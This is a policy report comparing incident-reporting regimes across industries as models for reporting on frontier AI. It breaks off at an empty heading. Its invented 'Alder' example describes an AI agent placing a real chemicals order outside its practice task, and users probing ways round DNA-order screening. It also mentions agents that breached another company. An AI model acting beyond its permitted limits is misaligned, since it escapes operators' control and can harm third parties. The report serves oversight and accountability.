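# Incident reporting for foundation models above agreed capability or risk thresholds

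## What a reporting system for powerful models has to track

Incident reporting means sending an account of an accident or near miss to a body that can learn from it or act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long relied on it, and researchers and governments are now extending it to foundation models. These are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models", and "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable foundation models of its time.

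Several parties are involved with a foundation model, and each knows something the others do not. The developer trains and tests it, and often uses it in-house before release. Other companies build products on it, such as a tutoring app or an agent (software in which the model takes actions by itself, like browsing the web or placing orders). Users work with those products. Third parties may be affected without ever using the model, like a mother who gets a call from a scammer using a clone of her daughter's voice. How much the developer can see depends on how the model is released. The law firm Slaughter and May, summarising a joint article by two UK regulators, describes a range from closed models to open ones, whose code or weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) anyone can view, modify and use. Once people run a copy on their own machines, the developer no longer sees what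 they do with it.

Users seldom report problems to the government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, cites a European Commission poll on consumer products. People with a problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI products follow the same pattern, the company that offers the app will hear of problems first, and a government that gets reports only from model developers will learn of them late or never.

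### Events, capabilities and use

A state has to distinguish three kinds of report that are often grouped together as "incident reporting". An incident report describes an event in which something went wrong or nearly did. A threshold notification states that a model has reached an agreed level of capability or risk, and it is due whether or not anything has gone wrong. A report on above-threshold use describes who uses such a model, for what, and with what signs of trouble.

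In an invented example, the developer of a model called Alder finds in February tests that people without laboratory training can use it to plan work that used to require a trained virologist. The government has named that level of ability as a threshold, so the developer files a threshold notification before anyone outside the company has used the model. The notification describes the test, the result and the safeguards in place. From March, 300 employees and 40 vetted research institutes work with Alder, and every quarter the developer reports how many organisations use it, in which fields, and how many requests the filters blocked. It also reports that it suspended two accounts because their holders kept asking how to get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In June the developer has to file an incident report because an agent built on Alder places a real order with a chemicals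 supplier. The agent had been instructed to practise on a copy of an ordering system, and a clerk cancelled the order because it looked odd.

If the government received only incident reports, it would first hear of Alder in June, and would learn about a stray order but nothing about virology. Threshold notifications alone would tell it in February what Alder can do, but nothing afterwards. A harm-based definition of "incident" would miss the two suspended accounts, which harmed nobody but are probably the most worrying fact in the story.

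*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinctions in its list of what developers could report. It lists incidents and near misses separately from evidence of dangerous capabilities, and both would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. Applications and usage trends are in a separate category that would go only to governments, because it also includes commercially sensitive details.

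The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* treats incident reporting as one-way reporting from a company to an authority in response to a specific event. Members inform one another about "capabilities of concern" under a separate voluntary agreement from March 2025. A government can therefore have a working incident regime and still learn nothing about a new capability. This was roughly the situation in the United States in September 2026. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026), a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, consumer harm or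 a sector-specific trigger. A House bill from June would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities as such (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim distinguish four stages in a sequence that ends in harm, and a report can come from any of them. A hazard is a condition of the system itself. Alder's agent, for example, cannot reliably tell a practice system from a live one. The hazard becomes a situation when the system comes into contact with the outside world, as when an engineer connects the agent to a network from which it can reach real suppliers. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the cancelled order. In a harm event, the order ships and somebody loses money or gets hurt. Wei and Heim call the first two stages "issues" and reserve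 "incident" for near misses and harm events.

Other bodies use the same words differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "AI incident" only when harm actually occurs. Its paper *Name it to tame it* calls an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard", so the OECD would class Alder's cancelled order as a hazard, while Wei and Heim would call it an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) explains that US federal guidance of October 2026 uses "control incident" for any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer feels an effect. Under that test Alder's order may well be a full incident. Anyone comparing figures from two systems first has to check which definition each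 system uses.

Near misses matter mainly because they are so common. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. It is not known whether AI incidents follow similar ratios. But for the rare and very severe harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, near misses may be almost the only events available to study.

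### Learning and accountability

Reporting helps developers learn what failed so that they and their competitors can prevent a repeat. It also supports accountability, by making those responsible correct the fault or face a penalty. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely serve both purposes in practice, because the two tend to call for opposite designs. A learning system needs many reports, including trivial and embarrassing ones, so it tends to offer confidentiality and keep the regulator at a distance. An accountability system usually needs a named company, a clear duty, a severe event and an authority that can impose a penalty. Few companies will report incidents if reporting is voluntary and the reports go straight to an agency that issues fines.

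A good report sets out which safeguard fell short, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew at the time. The conflict arises because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly the same information.

Evidence also supports accountability. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. These laws cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice. As a remedy, Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems with one goal each.

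The two purposes conflict most directly over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum holds that these mostly belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers would bury serious signals and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. The Forum's members would bear the burden of that duty, which is a reason to read its view with some care, but the concern about volume is real, and Wei and Heim share it. The two positions are also closer than they look, because GovAI pairs the duty with a trial of safe harbours, which are promises that a report made in good faith will not be used to punish the reporter, or will be used that way only within limits.

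### Four decisions

Before any of these reports can flow, somebody has to settle four questions. The examples for Alder are again invented.

| Decision | What it settles | For Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | Which models or developers have reporting duties at all | Its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations |
| Capability threshold | The level of ability at which extra duties begin | Novices can plan work that used to take a virologist |
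| Risk threshold | The most expected or probable harm that is acceptable | 0.1 expected deaths a year from misuse |
| Reporting trigger | The legal description of an event that must be reported | An agent acts on a live system outside its task |

The test for which models a reporting system covers is mostly chosen for convenience, since it should be easy to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Kolt and colleagues, its threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. California's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, Merken and Scarcella report. Any such threshold leaves some systems out. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue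 for reporting on open models and agents as well. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

Capability and risk are easy to confuse. Risk, in the OECD's definition, depends on the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, and both can change while the model stays the same. Suppose that with only the 40 institutes and the developer's staff using Alder, the chance of someone causing an outbreak that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected harm is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. Then the developer publishes the weights, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Expected harm is now one death a year, a hundred times as much, and Alder has not become any more able. A government with its risk threshold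 at 0.1 would accept the first arrangement and refuse the second. (Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, which is a large part of the case for capability thresholds.)

Wei and Heim list several ways to define what triggers a report: a rule could invite reports of any problem, list the reportable types, or tie the duty to report to outcomes, system behaviours or breaches of procedure. They think it is not yet clear which approach suits AI.

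If any one of the four is left undecided, the other three do not make up for it. Without a coverage threshold, a small firm adapting a downloaded model cannot tell whether it has any obligations to the state. Without a capability threshold, nothing requires the developer of Alder to notify the government in February. Without a risk threshold, the government receives the notification but has no agreed basis for deciding whether the safeguards are enough. Without a trigger, the developer decides for itself in June whether to report a cancelled order.

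### From voluntary databases to legal duties

The first AI incident collections had no such machinery, because they depended on the press and volunteers. The AI Incident Database began with an intentionally broad idea of an incident, which included a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causing a market crash, and a face-recognition match leading to the arrest of an innocent person. Its editors gather news coverage and merge reports of the same event into one entry. The AIAAIC repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) describes it as the largest crowdsourced collection. The OECD's monitor scans the news automatically and uses AI to write the labels.

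These collections made AI harms visible when no government was recording them, and researchers have based most of their classifications of AI failure on them. They cannot measure how often harm occurs, because the number of entries also depends on where editors look and what the media covers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster about Kosovo that was added because Atherton, an editor of the database, had decided to work backwards through the local press. TIME reported that the database's incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the increase to growing media attention.

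Definitions affect the totals even more. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1618 by the end of July, while OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September. By 5 December the monitor listed about 19,660, according to the OECD's count. Its software also files speeches as hazards, including a call for regulation by the UN human rights chief and a televised warning about swarms of agents by the head of Anthropic.

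For threshold purposes, the databases' more serious weakness is that they miss events that never reach the news. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the databases covered tangible harms from deployed systems but left out near misses and anticipated risks. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. A test result inside a developer would normally produce no entry. Press reports also usually lack the technical detail an investigator needs, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) acknowledges that a collection is only as useful for preventing repeat incidents as its metadata.

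Proposals for developers to report directly to governments took shape in 2023, when Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommended a voluntary pilot between leading developers and the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Developers would submit a "training run report" covering the results of capability tests and the computing power behind the model. They would send increasingly complete versions before training, during it, and before and after release, ideally with a month's notice of both training and release. The scheme would cover only models above some level of compute or general ability, and a policy manager with two technical experts could run it. In present terms, it combined a coverage threshold with an early form of threshold notification, but it did not include incident reports. Mulani and Whittlestone also noted that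 a developer that must share alarming test results may choose to run fewer tests, a problem that still has no good solution. They suggested assurances about how government could use the information, and perhaps protection from liability.

In March 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a broader scheme for the United States, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and an open channel for the public, all under one federal standard. The same year, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience urged the British government to build its own capacity to monitor incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

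These proposals are now of historical interest, and several jurisdictions have binding reporting duties. By July 2025, Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions with mandates covering general-purpose AI, China and the European Union, though the EU's had not yet taken effect. US states including California have since adopted their own. These duties have not yet ensured that governments learn of incidents first. GovAI observed in September 2026 that the public had learned of that year's serious incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers' own announcements.

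## How aviation, rail, medicine and data protection report accidents and near misses

Older industries have already tried most of the reporting designs that governments are considering for AI, and some of those designs failed. Wei and Heim compared systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. (Nuclear power is more useful as a model for threshold notifications than for accident reports.)

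Each reporting system can be described by seven choices. Its designers choose a policy goal, either learning or accountability, and decide who submits reports and who receives them. They also choose which incidents to cover, which may be safety incidents, where a technical system harms people outside it; security incidents, where outsiders attack the system; or rights incidents, such as a breach of civil liberties. They decide how far an event must progress from hazard to harm before a report is due, and whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory. The reporter's identity can be open, confidential (the receiver knows it and keeps it secret) or anonymous (only the reporter knows it). Finally, the receiver may share or publish the information, audit the company or take regulatory action.

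The table shows these choices for five American systems. Aviation staff report their own mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and railway staff use the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which is modeled on ASRS. The other three are the reports that drug and device makers must send to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state laws on data breaches, and a federal order on crashes of automated vehicles.

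| Choice | ASRS | C3RS | FDA manufacturer reports | State breach laws | Automated vehicle order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Mainly accountability | Accountability | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Staff of railroads that joined, to NASA | Manufacturers, to the FDA | Companies, to the state attorney general | Carmakers and operators, to the road safety regulator |
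| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security | Safety |
| Stage | Hazards and near misses | Near misses | Harm and malfunctions | Breaches | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Confidential | Known to the regulator | Known to the regulator | Known to the regulator |
| What follows | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Review team proposes fixes | Database, possible regulatory action | Possible enforcement | Investigation, possible recall |

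The two voluntary systems follow the learning design throughout, and the three mandatory ones follow the accountability design. Wei and Heim find much the same split across the nine industries they studied. They chose their examples deliberately and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is better evidence of which design choices occur together than of which work best.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

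In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood its instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021).

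The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA began running it in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would "discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has good reason not to tell the agency that can suspend their licence. NASA has aviation expertise but no power over pilots or airlines. The FAA still helps pay for the system and grants the immunity.

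Pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone crews and members of the public can file a report online or by post. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If the report describes a hazardous situation, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They group reports of the same event, choose which ones to analyse in full, and may phone the people who filed those to clear up details.

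Because of those phone calls, the system has to be confidential rather than anonymous. The top of the form, called the ID strip, carries the reporter's name and address and the date. After the analysis, NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing, deletes those details from its computers, and destroys the original report. Only a coded record remains, in a database that anyone can search. By September 2022 the database held about 220,500 reports, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. That is roughly one for every nine that NASA had received. NASA states that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

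In return the FAA waives its penalties. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

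The ID strip is the proof. The arrangement does not cover accidents, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA regardless.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It had also published 527 issues of a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which prints excerpts from reports for other crews to learn from. The number of reports rose from about 400 a month in the first years to 8,841 a month in 2023. After one alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for a holding pattern, and set a date for correcting them. NASA cannot order such changes and depends on the airport or the FAA to make them.

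These totals don't measure how often things go wrong in the air, because people choose what to report and have an extra reason to report when they fear a penalty. ASRS is better judged by the hazards it has found that no other source had revealed, and Wei and Heim conclude on that basis that it has worked as a learning system.

A government could copy much of this for AI, including the expert body that receives reports but cannot punish, the quick screening and the published lessons. The incentive to report would be harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots a valuable waiver because it can otherwise suspend their certificates. An AI engineer has no certificate to lose and probably worries more about an employer or a lawsuit, and a regulator's waiver would not protect against either.

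Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Tens of thousands of pilots could have made a reported altitude error, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a competitor might recognise one of them from a description of the test or agent involved. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete sharply and have been reluctant to share technical details even when no incident has occurred. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and an AI regulator as close to developers as the FAA is to airlines could give the impression of regulatory capture.

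### Why the railway copy stalled

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) modelled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and began a pilot in 2007. NASA has handled the reports since 2010. An employee usually has three working days to file one. NASA removes the identifying details and, after at least 30 days, sends the report to the railroad's peer review team, which normally consists of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors. The team looks for the root cause and recommends a fix, and management decides whether to carry it out.

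GAO reported that 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined by August 2022, none of them Class I, the largest freight railroads. The participants employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 workers who could have taken part.

GAO asked 14 railroads why they had not joined the reporting system. Ten of them, including all seven Class I companies, said they already had internal reporting systems. Six objected to the protection from discipline, and three of these feared that employees would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five thought the system was too slow, and five doubted its confidentiality. One Class I railroad disliked having an FRA representative on the review team because that person is generally an inspector. GAO's sample does not represent small railroads, but it includes all the large companies whose absence did the most damage.

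A pilot can report to NASA without anyone's permission, and the FAA gives up only its own penalties. A railroad worker can report only if the employer has signed an agreement with the FRA that gives up the employer's right to discipline the worker. Employers are free to refuse these terms, which is probably the main reason a design that worked in aviation did not spread on the railways.

Railroads that did join had trouble with the definition of a "close call". At one, 8% to 10% of reports described events that management already knew about and was considering disciplining employees for. The review team spent most of its meetings arguing over whether those employees had qualified for protection. Other reports had too little detail to use, such as one that read, in full, "I was speeding." Some small railroads had hardly any reports, and one had received a single report since joining in 2019.

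C3RS may nevertheless have made the participating railroads safer. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites an FRA analysis in which accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads and by 3% at others over the same period. Railroads that volunteer may be improving for other reasons, and many of the participants are passenger lines, so the whole difference can't be attributed to C3RS.

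Participation was also fragile. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had joined C3RS, but its unions temporarily withdrew during a contract dispute and after management introduced a zero-tolerance safety policy. In April 2016 an Amtrak train struck a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers and injuring 39 other people. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many involving broken safety rules, and concluded that a programme like C3RS could have prevented the accident.

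After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, all the Class I freight railroads promised to join the federal Confidential Close Call Reporting System. By August 2025 none had fully joined. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, ran a trial with two unions in three cities, and BNSF also ran a trial. A working group of railroads, unions and officials reached an impasse in March 2025. At about that time, BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, said 30 short-line and passenger railroads were taking part.

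The FRA has since made joining the scheme easier. Each participant used to need a waiver from rules that oblige railroads to revoke the certificates of engineers and conductors for certain violations. The FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) wrote the exemption into the regulations but left participation voluntary. Since the FRA had never refused a waiver, reducing the paperwork is unlikely to persuade the big railroads to join. In July 2026 the agency was still evaluating a pilot program at a single Class I railroad. A bill introduced in February would instead require the Class I railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* (2026).

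For AI, the rail case is the more worrying precedent. Large AI developers, like Class I railroads, have their own safety teams and can plausibly argue that an outside scheme duplicates their work. FRA officials replied to the railroads that an internal system does not pass its warnings to other companies. This is why TWA did not benefit from United's warning about its near miss. A government that wants voluntary reports from AI engineers should let them report without their employer's signature. The railway experience suggests that it will have to require any reports it wants from companies.

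The absence of unions may be less of an obstacle than Wei and Heim suggest. Four labour organisations told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that employees would not trust a scheme their union had not signed. The FRA replied that C3RS already runs at railroads where some or all staff have no union, and that management there usually appoints employees to the review team. It called these programmes a success but did not say how many reports they receive, so it did not fully answer the unions' objection.

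### Mandatory and voluntary reports in medicine

The FDA requires manufacturers to report drug reactions and device malfunctions, and doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily. MedWatch, its central reporting system, has separate forms for different reporters. A 2015 analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the database because the law requires them to, so without that requirement the FDA would probably receive far fewer.

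Voluntary reports still add information. In a study of one emergency department, healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found some that the staff had not reported. But *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. This was one reason the paper proposed a three-channel scheme for AI.

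Fear of lawsuits also discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. The survey measured intentions, so actual reporting might rise less than this figure suggests.

A reporting rule that covers only serious harm can miss nearly all the incidents that staff report. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim quote, fewer than ten of every 1,000 reports that staff filed involved major harm.

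The ratio depends heavily on definitions. The same study found between four and five no-harm events for every harmful one, but more than 80 for every event with major harm. These figures cover only incidents that staff reported, so the ratio among all events may differ.

Combining a manufacturer's duty to report with voluntary reports suits AI well, but AI incidents often lack a victim who can help trace the harm to a product. Someone who develops a rash after starting a new tablet can see a doctor, who may suspect the tablet and know its maker. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice has no easy way of finding out which model produced it. If a user obtains instructions for making a toxin and does nothing with them for a year, there is no victim yet. In such cases, detection depends on the developer's own monitoring, so a duty to report is only as effective as that monitoring.

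Medicine is also a single sector, with regulators who know its products, while a foundation model may be used in a bank, a school and a chemicals firm at the same time. Wei and Heim see a closer parallel in pesticides, which can harm both the farm worker who sprays them and a shopper hundreds of miles away. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies are all involved in reporting those harms. This system is complicated, but a single channel would miss some people who know about harms.

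Overlap between channels can be useful too. A study of collisions between birds or other wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. For AI, this supports taking reports from app companies and users even where the developer has a duty to report, provided that somebody matches the duplicates.

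### Data breaches, cars and the wording of a trigger

There is little good evidence that a reporting duty changes company behaviour, which makes Kesari's 2023 study of US data breach laws valuable. It found a 10.1% fall in identity theft complaints where companies had to report to the state attorney general. Because states adopted and amended these laws at different times, Kesari could compare complaints in states that had adopted a provision with complaints in a combination of states that had not, weighted so that both had followed similar paths beforehand. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, since many victims never complain, but a law of this kind gives consumers no obvious reason to complain less.

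The same study shows the harm an exemption can do. Some states did not require a report if the stolen data had been encrypted, reasonably assuming that thieves could not read it. According to Wei and Heim, companies then also did not report breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

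An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. If it excused developers from reporting the theft of encrypted model weights, it would need to specify what happens when the thief also has the key. An exemption for misuse that a filter blocked would have a similar weakness if the user then rephrased the request and got the answer.

Companies have benefited just as much from vague wording. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, once left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. During its investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language, or maintained that a fault was unrelated to safety. One later voluntarily recalled cars for the same faults the agency had identified. AI developers would have even more room for this kind of argument, because engineers broadly agree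 on what a brake should do but not yet on what counts as unsafe behaviour by an agent.

NHTSA set a much tighter trigger for automated vehicles. Its standing general order, first issued in 2021, is one of the few existing mandates for reporting incidents with AI systems of any kind. It covers self-driving vehicles and cars whose driver assistance steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. A crash can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly.

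The 30-second rule is the part most worth copying, because nobody has to decide whether the software caused the crash before filing a report, and a crash must still be reported if control returns to the driver two seconds before impact. A rule for AI agents could work in the same way. The developer would report certain kinds of damage whenever an agent had been active on the affected system shortly beforehand, and investigators would determine the cause later. The rule would still depend on someone noticing the damage, which may be harder than noticing a crash. Crashes happen at a particular time and place, usually with a witness, while an agent may copy a customer list without visibly changing anything.

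Crash report totals are also hard to interpret. Dixon and Frase note that reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot rose sharply between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. The order took effect partway through that period, so some of the rise must reflect the new duty to report. Manufacturers are hard to compare too, because a company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of crashes that a competitor never hears about. The same would happen with foundation models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see far more misuse than one that has released the weights, and would file more reports even if its model were safer.

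## How nuclear power, pathogen laboratories, chemical sites and banks report activity above a limit

Some rules require a report when an activity exceeds a set limit, even if nobody has been hurt or done anything improper. A chemical company notifies the authorities because its site holds ten tonnes of chlorine, and a bank notifies the US Treasury because a customer has paid in more than 10,000 dollars in cash. A pilot, by contrast, files a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System because something went wrong. Rules based on limits are the closest existing precedents for threshold notifications and for reports on above-threshold use.

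### Operating limits in a nuclear licence

Every US power reactor has Technical Specifications, which form part of its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state the conditions under which it may run. Some limits apply to physical quantities, such as the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and many others apply to equipment. A typical equipment limit requires two working emergency diesel generators, and if one fails, the operators often have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting the reactor down. The company that runs the plant derives the limits from its safety analysis, and the NRC approves them. Changing a limit requires a licence amendment.

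Two federal rules set the deadlines for reports. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* covers urgent calls to the NRC's operations centre, and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* covers written reports. (The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations.)

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It declares an emergency, or departs from its Technical Specifications to protect the public |
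| 4 hours | It begins a shutdown that the Technical Specifications require, or a running reactor trips unexpectedly |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days, in writing | It completes a required shutdown, or finds that it operated in a way the Technical Specifications prohibit |

A plant that operates outside the limits must file a written report, but does not have to make an urgent call for that reason alone. The report is required even if the plant discovers the breach long after it ended, as long as it happened within the previous three years. Breaches of purely administrative requirements are exempt, and so is a late safety test if the plant then carries out the test and the equipment passes.

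NRC's *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* includes an undramatic breach reported by the Callaway plant in October 2024. One of the plant's control room air conditioning systems was out of service at the same time as the emergency generator on the opposite side of the plant. Each side is supposed to back up the other, so having both out at once was prohibited, even though either outage might have been tolerable alone. A system that collected only accident reports would probably not have included this event.

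The written report must be detailed enough for someone who knows nuclear plants, but not this particular one, to follow the whole event. It explains how the plant discovered each failure and, if known, what caused it. It identifies the manufacturer and model of each failed component, so other plants can check whether they have the same part. The company must also assess what backup equipment was available, refer to similar earlier events at the plant, and name a person the NRC can call.

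During an event, a nuclear plant must keep reporting to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". An AI rule could use almost the same wording. A developer may see a model do something alarming weeks before anyone can explain it, and a duty to report only confirmed causes would give the developer a reason to wait.

Nuclear plants file few urgent reports. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* gives the average number of non-emergency notifications for each trigger between 2000 and 2022, which add up to about 3.6 per reactor per year. Shutdowns required by the Technical Specifications account for 0.17, or about one every six years at a given reactor. The second most common trigger, at 0.53, is a planned news release or a notification to another government agency. This trigger has little to do with how dangerous an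 event is, but according to NRC training material, the agency also needs prompt information to respond to public concern.

Even so, the industry has been trying to shrink the list. The original 1980 rule required plants to report 12 types of event within an hour. Later amendments introduced the longer deadlines, and the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports on events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notifications. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a staff paper to the commissioners, recommended dropping six of the triggers, including faults that could have stopped a safety system from working. By the NRC's averages, those six produce about 2.6 notifications per reactor per year,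 or roughly seven in every ten notifications.

The NRC estimated that the industry would save a net total of about $4.0 million in operating costs over the remaining life of the fleet, before discounting, or around $2,800 per reactor per year. This is trivial for a nuclear plant, which suggests that cost alone doesn't explain the petition. Companies may also dislike the publicity, since the NRC normally posts each notification on its website by the next business day.

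NRC staff disagreed about the proposal. Furstenau accepted that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but argued that inspections and the 60-day reports would keep the agency sufficiently informed. One employee formally objected that the change would reduce openness and shift work to the inspectors stationed at each plant. Another proposed keeping several of the triggers and lengthening the eight-hour deadline instead. This seems the better compromise, since a report after two days is still far more useful than none. The matter was still open in September 2026, when the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor regulation. The overhaul would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

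### The INES scale

A separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), rates how serious a nuclear event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Events without safety significance rate 0. The country where the event happened assigns the rating, and the IAEA asks countries to share information about events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

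Three things can raise the rating: harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and loss of the layers of protection that prevent accidents. An event that only weakens those layers can reach level 3. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The event was rated level 3, although nothing escaped and nobody was hurt.

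INES is a tool for public communication and should not determine what a company reports, because early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 within a week and to level 7 a month after the tsunami. An AI severity scale would be useful if, like INES, it gave weight to lost safeguards. But if developers had to report only incidents at "level 3" or above, they would have to judge severity when they knew least about the incident.

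### Dangerous pathogens

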